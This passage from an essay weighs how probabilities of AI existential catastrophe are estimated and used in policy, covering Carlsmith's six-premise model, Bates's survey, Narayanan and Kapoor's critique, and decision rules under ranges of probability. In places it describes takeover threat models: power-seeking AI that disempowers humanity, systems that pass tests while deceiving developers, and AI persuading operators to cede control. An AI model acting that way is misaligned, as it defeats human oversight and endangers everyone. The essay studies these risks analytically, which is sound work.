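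Stating numbers can also expose mistakes, including one in Hickman's own example. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2% because they already expected it. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original total. Hickman calls the sceptic's increase tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. If the sceptic had said "negligible" and then "a bit more worrying", nobody could have noticed the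 problem.

Critics often say that a bare percentage hides how little the forecaster knows. Alexander agrees but doesn't think this matters. A probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence there is, so 50% can be right for both a fair coin and an unfamiliar one. Ordinary language works the same way. Alexander says "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. In a conversation, anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask, but people who read "10%" in a headline can't, which is a good reason to publish a confidence rating with the number, as the IPCC does.

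Alexander also explains why a good forecaster's number is better than a guess. Suppose Samotsvety, a well-calibrated team of top forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and the figure would rise or fall sensibly as news came in. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment.

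A p(doom) has few of these advantages. Nobody can check its calibration, and well-informed people have not arrived at similar figures. People can still revise it sensibly in response to news. Alexander, who gives a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100, accepts that people should treat such numbers as more tentative than a forecast about impeachment.

Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing would have to say 50%, and that people find this absurd because they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the answer for someone who knows nothing depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they divide them into extinction, a permanent loss of control that everyone survives, and neither, they would give each a third. The useful part of Alexander's argument is that people have relevant knowledge and can summarise their judgement of it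 in a number.

Hickman thinks much of the value of giving a number lies in asking how particular events would change it. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern US presidential election using only the results from before 1804. Acton still thought it worth asking, for example, how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds.

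### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report shows how to build up a probability from smaller judgements. Carlsmith wrote it in 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. It covers one route to existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

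Carlsmith divides the route into six premises about what happens by 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
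| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. Carlsmith stops at 80% because companies might be able to do most tasks with collections of specialised systems that don't plan strategically. The 40% for the third premise is low partly because a system would have to behave well in tests and badly later. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the system is deceiving its developers. The fourth premise requires people to respond badly to earlier, smaller accidents. Even then, a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so Carlsmith thinks the world might still recover control.

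Carlsmith treated 5% as a tentative estimate. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the six premises.

The separate figures are useful to people who disagree with the total. Someone who is now certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which gives 7.9% if nothing else changes. The figures also show where people disagree. Carlsmith's appendix shortens the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again come to about 5%. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking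 AI an existential risk?”* and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, but the disagreement about whether the technology will arrive accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The rest comes from the other two premises, which concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether unsafe ones would disempower humanity.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low, because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50% chance. When Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied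 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three common errors. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier stages having happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

The first error can be very large. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step by itself will correctly give it 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability of all six is about 27%, because in the hard case they all happen 53% of the time. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to make safe, so the second step should get 82% and the later ones about 90%. Yudkowsky argues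 that few people would give such high numbers to steps they have only imagined.

Carlsmith knew about these problems. His probabilities are explicitly conditional on the earlier premises, and he says he would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit all six premises. The three-premise version was supposed to test whether the number of steps mattered, but it is a weak test because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that the framing may lower people's estimates, because Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong rather than what people must do to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

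Yudkowsky recommends never estimating a probability by multiplying the chances of a series of steps, which seems too strong. He criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. His *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method as a way to make people think through the steps and avoid the common over-optimism about plans. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. Six independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance that at least one happens, so someone can raise the total by listing more routes. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but the answer is only as accurate as the conditional estimates, which are likely to be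 too low for long chains.

### Which average?

The health economist Alex Bates had a different objection to estimates like Carlsmith's. A single figure for each step hides how uncertain it is, and Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this makes people overestimate the danger. Bates asked 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The average answers for the steps ran from 57% to 97% and multiplied to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. The product is lower, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by 4.5 percentage points.

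Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a program randomly picked one person's answer to each of the six steps, usually a different person each time, and multiplied the answers. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. The method came from a paper on why we see no signs of alien civilisations, another problem in which people multiply several very uncertain numbers.

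A simpler example shows why the result is so low. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each could equally well be 10%, 50% or 90%. That gives nine equally likely combinations:

| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First step 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean of the nine results is 25%, the median (the middle result) is 9%, and the geometric mean (the ninth root of their product) is 12.7%. If either step has a low probability, the total is at most 9% even if the other has a high probability, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number bigger. Bates is therefore right that most of the possibilities can be much less risky than the mean.

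But the mean is still the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking. Suppose there were 900 planets, 100 for each combination in the table. About one of the safest 100 would suffer a catastrophe, as would 81 of the most dangerous 100. The total would be about 225 of the 900, or 25%. An insurer that set its prices using the median or the geometric mean would lose money.

Bates got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 forecasts. The ordinary mean of the forecast probabilities was about 9.6%. There are good arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions about one question, and it has done well in some tests. But it is the wrong choice if the 5,000 forecasts represent different ways the world might be, which is how Bates interprets them.

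Mixing different people's answers also lowered the result. Someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, and the random picks break that connection. In reply to a reader, Bates kept each person's six answers together and got higher figures. The same survey can therefore produce very different estimates:

| How the answers are combined | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- |
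| Average of the direct answers about overall risk | 23.2% |
| Average answer for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, then the mean | 17.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed, then the mean | 9.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, then the geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed, then the geometric mean | 1.6% |

Bates's advice about research doesn't depend on the 1.6%. Bates compares the situation to that of a homeowner who thinks their house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring. The owner should find out who did the wiring before spending much on insurance. In the survey, answers about whether people could contain a power-seeking AI best separated low-risk from high-risk forecasts, so Bates suggests studying that question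 first.

### What consistency cannot provide

The rules of probability can't determine which of these estimates is closest to the truth, because they only require a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone can follow all the rules and still be badly wrong about the world. Soares's 77% and a sceptic's one in a million can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs, and no bookmaker could exploit either person's beliefs to guarantee a profit.

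Robins's estimate of 17.42% has the same limitation. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the probabilities for the 11 claims give 42.22%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, had given a median of 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave their figure a weight of 60% and the 42.22% a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

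Robins calls the 60% "largely arbitrary" and says a logarithmic adjustment would also have been possible. With the same weights, a geometric average of the odds gives 4.9%. Robins looked for an established rule for how far to defer to forecasters one only partly trusts, but found none.

Better evidence could make starting beliefs matter less, as it has for asteroids, but a p(doom) still depends heavily on them. Karger thinks it is important to record people's estimates of extinction risk, but says that researchers don't yet know how to get people to forecast very improbable events reliably, and that the estimates could be too high or too low.

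## The case for keeping the numbers out of policy

If a government restricts AI because of a 10% chance of catastrophe, the people it restricts can reasonably ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give them a good answer. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would want evidence before taking it seriously. They believe people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the subject is AI, because most probabilities they see come from a sound method.

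### Cases, theories and hunches

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first considers estimating risk from the frequency of past events. For car accidents, changing the reference class might change an estimate by only about 20%, but political events are harder to estimate. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so anyone estimating the chance that Greece would leave had to choose between comparisons with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no information about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

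A theory could make up for the lack of past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and can predict everything about the search except which bust holds the jewel. AI researchers have no such theory. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are correct, they don't help determine whether people could control the AI.

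The remaining way to estimate the probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. In the participants' written reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models of how things could go wrong, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who rely on judgement still need cases or a theory, even though they don't have to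 show them.

Choosing the forecasters with the best records doesn't solve this. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown that they can predict alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that a forecaster could habitually overestimate very rare events without it showing in their record.

### Justifying a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using p(doom) to restrict what people may do, because a government that trusts a hunch can take away other people's freedom, whereas an investor who does so risks their own money. They do not object to AI forecasting as research, and they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for unique events. They also welcome forecasts of nearer developments, such as AI's effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a track record on these.

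Narayanan and Kapoor base this argument on what they call a core principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". For example, a government shouldn't ban a food because its ministers' religion forbids it, since that gives citizens of other faiths no reason they could accept. They think restrictions based on p(doom) estimates have the same problem. If a government stopped companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, many researchers and small businesses would lose something valuable, and someone else's hunch about the future would give them no reason to accept the loss.

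Some people have opposed AI laws for this reason. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that the opponents of California's AI safety bill included scholars as well as self-interested companies. Many of the scholars thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons would convince only people who already shared its assumptions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes him as wanting an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". However, the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

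The principle would count against restrictions even if the real probability of catastrophe were 10%, as long as nobody could show it. That is hard to accept, because leaving companies alone also affects people who never agreed to it. A person who might die in an AI catastrophe could reasonably reject the belief that present precautions are good enough. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, makes a similar point about waiting for more certainty: "delay carries its own risks".

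Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they don't want governments to do nothing, but that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Those people must justify their probabilities, including against concerns that they are too high. This reply will satisfy only people who already think the freedom to release a model deserves more protection than the safety of those it might harm.

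In 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* set out a more graduated standard. It responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation. Under this standard, a measure needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The paper accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. It calls American export controls on AI chips modest, but raises concerns about a licensing system in which officials decide which models companies may release.

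They also give examples of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These cases are good reasons to distrust alarm about new technology, but nobody thought encryption could kill everyone, so being wrong about it would have done much less harm.

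### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that p(doom) estimates are inflated as well as unreliable. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Anyone who believes this can reasonably fear that some of the changes will be terrible. In the smaller AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasters are a biased sample too, because their community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Forecasters who were biased about elections would find out after a few elections, but there is little evidence to correct a bias about AI. The organisers of the 2022 tournament reported that few people changed their minds.

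Scoring rules could add to the problem. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty depends on the probability they gave to whatever actually happened, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero:

| Forecast | Penalty if the event doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | infinite |

Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they conclude that unsure forecasters will score best by giving the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. The forecast with the best expected score is the mean, about 0.34%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the scoring rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what we mean by the forecaster's true belief. But the mean is the right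 number for deciding whether to pay for a precaution, as it was with Bates's survey, so rewarding it is not a bias.

For distant events, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone entering a similar tournament now could start from the published medians and make only small changes. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned more about AI.

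In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that even plentiful data may be little help. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the chance of an attack falls in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of about three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal warns against trusting this estimate, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. If the line on a graph of the pattern curved down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

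The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. In one survey, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal thinks people fixed on the sort of number the question brought to mind, with percentages prompting answers above 1% and "1 in X" prompting odds like a lottery's.

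People may also overestimate out of modesty. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. But some of titotal's other reasons would lead people to underestimate, since they avoid distressing information and tend to expect the future to resemble the present. An influential person's first guess can also spread through a community, whether it is too high or too low.

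titotal argues more directly for inflation in a later essay, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). If someone ranks many threats using unreliable estimates, the one that comes top is likely to be one they overestimated. Suppose threat A has a real probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. An eightfold error about A would raise it to 2% and put it first, even if the estimate for B were nearly right. titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and gets about a third of them wrong by a factor of more than 100. The median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

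This result depends heavily on how common serious threats are. In the simulation, only about one threat in 100,000 has a real probability of 1% or more, so an estimate of 1% is almost always too high. titotal chose this distribution because earthquakes, wars and wildfires follow similar ones, but no data exist on how extinction risks are really distributed, and titotal says the answer could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The ranking problem is still a good reason to be suspicious of the threat at the top of anyone's list.

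These arguments do not show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate it, but find those reasons less persuasive and do not discuss them. They also quote Bostrom's point that, for unlikely disasters, the chance that an assessment is wrong often matters more than the assessment itself. They take this to mean that forecasts must be guesses, because no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is mistaken. But Bostrom's point also weakens reassuring estimates. Suppose an official puts the risk at 0.01% but accepts a 5% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%. The overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, about 50 times the original.

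### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what governments would do with the numbers. In a cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts the same as 80 million certain deaths. A government that took this seriously might increase spending on AI safety many times over or stop AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever live. If that is ten thousand trillion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts the same as ten million deaths, so almost any precaution seems worthwhile.

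Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is minute, because the reward for belief is infinite. The comparison is fair for a risk of one in a billion, and Weitzman's infinite climate losses raised a similar difficulty. But it is a weak answer to Hubinger, because someone who refuses to board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing isn't making Pascal's wager. If governments believed the risk was 1%, they would have good reason to act even if they ignored everyone not yet born. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, which is why they think it so important that the estimates lack a sound method.

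### What people use the numbers for

Some critics doubt that people exchange p(doom) figures to make decisions. Harford points out that predictions also serve as small talk, attract attention and build reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, borrowed ideas from Newton that didn't work especially well, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. Harford agrees that people need to discuss how to prevent AI from killing everyone, but asks whether swapping numbers is a good way to start. Arguing about AI may also distract people from nuclear war or pandemics.

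Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. They therefore prefer a warning without a probability, such as the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, although they strongly disagree with its claims. Gold also wants people at AI companies to explain, without giving a number, how things could go wrong. Hickman's reply that words are even vaguer than numbers applies here, but Khan's listeners had her number and still couldn't tell how worried she was.

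Numbers about smaller disasters may be more useful. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harm from AI at several scales, from a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths up to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

### Policies for a wide range of risks

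Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set probabilities aside and look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. They themselves assume that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects spread only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. They recommend building resilience, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage.

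*AI as Normal Technology* sorts the proposals into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skills, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. The fourth includes encouraging competition and the release of open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere have good AI. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

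Resilience can be illustrated with biological weapons. AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders and governments track dangerous materials, they can stop some attackers, whether they learned from an AI or a textbook. For cybersecurity, the 2026 Knight Institute essay draws on the history of the internet. For years, software tools have been finding security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could use them for free, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

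They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI, partly because incident databases rely on news reports. Governments could fund better research, require reporting, and consider how much each AI policy would help people learn.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took this further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning if AI starts to improve itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI systems produced. In 2024, Narayanan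 and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about existential risk. These tests could provide some, at least about one way people might lose control of AI.

Resilience has become popular. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, propose a resilience agenda for critical infrastructure, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Resilience may appeal partly because, unlike restrictions on what companies can release, it doesn't impose costs on AI companies.

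Resilience requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this. They suspect this is why restrictions on a few companies look attractive. A more basic limitation is that resilience helps people recover, and they can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. The first three groups of policies would be worth having at any level of risk, but if the risk is high they may be far from enough.

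### Would restrictions increase the risk?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands would increase the risk. If most businesses relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access to study safety. Governments might also neglect other defences and be unprepared when somebody leaked or copied the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because the techniques are widely known.

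These reasons are plausible, but Hickman is right that the conclusion is also a forecast, and no reference class or tested theory supports it either. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with comparisons to nuclear weapons, encryption and computer worms, although they reject historical comparisons as a basis for p(doom). They could reply that they use history only for qualitative lessons, which their 2024 essay allows, and that they don't need a number to oppose a restriction. But they also acknowledge that the effects of any policy, including inaction, are uncertain in both direction and size. They therefore have good grounds to doubt that restrictions would work, but not to be confident that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely.

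Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Even a few months might matter. Some critics agree with their policies but not with their view of AI. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't make it normal, but that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may be correct because defenders must keep up with attackers who are improving quickly.

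Open-weight models are the hardest case for a policy meant to work however large the risk turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open releases for now and be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. But a government that later banned open releases could not reliably recall the models people had already downloaded.

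## The case for using ranges and choosing policies that hold up across them

Someone can have good reasons to think the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20% but no reason to pick a particular figure in that range. Subjective Bayesians would still ask for a single figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the estimate out of policy altogether. Others think it is more honest to give the range, and that governments should look for policies that would have acceptable results across all of it. Planners already do this for some problems, including London's flood defences.

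### The Ellsberg urn

The best-known argument for ranges comes from a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. You draw one marble and can win a prize by betting on its colour:

| Bet | Number of winning marbles |
| --- | --- |
| Red | 30 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
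| Blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because if red is more probable than blue, then "red or yellow" must be more probable than "blue or yellow".

A strict Bayesian concludes that these people have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another explanation, that people suspect the person offering the bet of rigging it. It also notes that some experiments found the pattern less often than researchers usually assume. Those who favour ranges think the choices are reasonable. A person who gives one-third to both red and blue uses the same number for a probability they know and one they don't. Alexander was content with that, but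 the urn choices suggest that many people want the amount of evidence to affect their decisions.

An imprecise probability is a belief stated as a set of probabilities instead of one. For the urn, the probability of red is exactly one-third and the probability of blue is anything from zero to two-thirds. One way to picture this is as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. They all agree about red and disagree about blue. The idea also makes sense of the person who would pay at most 5 pence for a £1 ticket on some event and sell it for no less than 20 pence, since their range for the event is 5% to 20%. (The IPCC's ranges are different. "2 to 5°C" is a range of temperatures with one probability attached to it, whereas here the probability itself varies.)

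### Three rules for one choice

A range doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. Suppose a government must either let AI companies continue at full speed or slow them down. Continuing is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe and −1,000 if there is one. Slowing is worth 6 or −1,000, but it halves the probability of catastrophe, p. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The expected values are:

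Continuing: 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p

Slowing: 6 × (1 − p/2) − 1,000 × p/2 = 6 − 503p

They are equal when 507p = 4, which gives a break-even probability of about 0.8%. Below that, continuing is better, and above it slowing is:

| p | Continuing | Slowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 2% | −10.2 | −4.1 |
| 20% | −192.0 | −94.6 |

A government whose range is 0.1% to 20% needs a rule for choosing between them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule called maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range. If P is the set of probabilities that the government takes seriously, and E(a, p) is the expected value of option a when the probability is p, the rule is:

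Choose the a that maximises: the minimum of E(a, p) over all p in P

The lowest value is −192 for continuing and −94.6 for slowing, so the government should slow down.

Minimax regret looks instead at how much better the government could have done. The regret of an option at a given p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option at that p:

Choose the a that minimises: the maximum of [best E at p − E(a, p)] over all p in P

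The largest regret from continuing is at 20%, where slowing would have been 97.4 better. The largest regret from slowing is 3.5, at 0.1%, so this rule also favours slowing.

Robust satisficing starts from a minimum acceptable result, t, and looks for the option that reaches it over as much of the range as possible:

Choose the a that maximises: the share of P in which E(a, p) is at least t

If the government only wants to avoid an expected loss, t is zero. Continuing meets that target up to a p of 0.99% and slowing meets it up to 1.19%, so slowing is again the better choice. A government that set t at 5 would choose to continue, because continuing meets that target up to a p of 0.50%, while slowing meets it only up to 0.20%.

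If the range instead stops at 0.5%, continuing is better at every point in it, and the government doesn't need a special rule. The decision therefore depends mostly on the top of the range. Moving the bottom from 0.1% to zero would raise the largest regret of slowing only from 3.5 to 4. But moving the top above 0.8% changes the choice from continuing to slowing under maxmin expected utility, and moving it above about 1.5% does the same under minimax regret. With a top of 1.2%, the government would slow under the first rule and continue under the second.

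For a choice between two options like these, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as a single probability. For a range of 0.1% to 20%, the midpoint is about 10%, so a person who adopted the rule to avoid choosing a probability would in effect have chosen 10%.

The older maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. It can't help here, because both options can end in −1,000. Sunstein shows another weakness with two options, one ranging from −5 to 10 and the other from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first, which gives up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst. That may be sensible if the last unit is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is and what avoiding it would sacrifice. For AI, he thinks that could include extraordinary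 gains in money, health and safety.

### Break-even analysis

The 0.8% in the example came entirely from the payoffs, so the decision-maker only has to judge whether p is higher or lower. Regulators use this approach, called break-even analysis, when they can't attach probabilities to the benefits of a rule. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator should go ahead. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he recommends the method to financial regulators but admits it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis.

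Break-even analysis works only when the uncertainty has limits. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, as when a risk is known to be between 1% and 5%. It can't settle whether to allow a technology if the benefits could be anywhere from nothing to $2 trillion, the harms could be anywhere from nothing to human extinction, and there is no information about the probabilities.

The economist Charles Jones has calculated break-even probabilities for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest acceptable chance is:

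1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with the AI if everyone survives)

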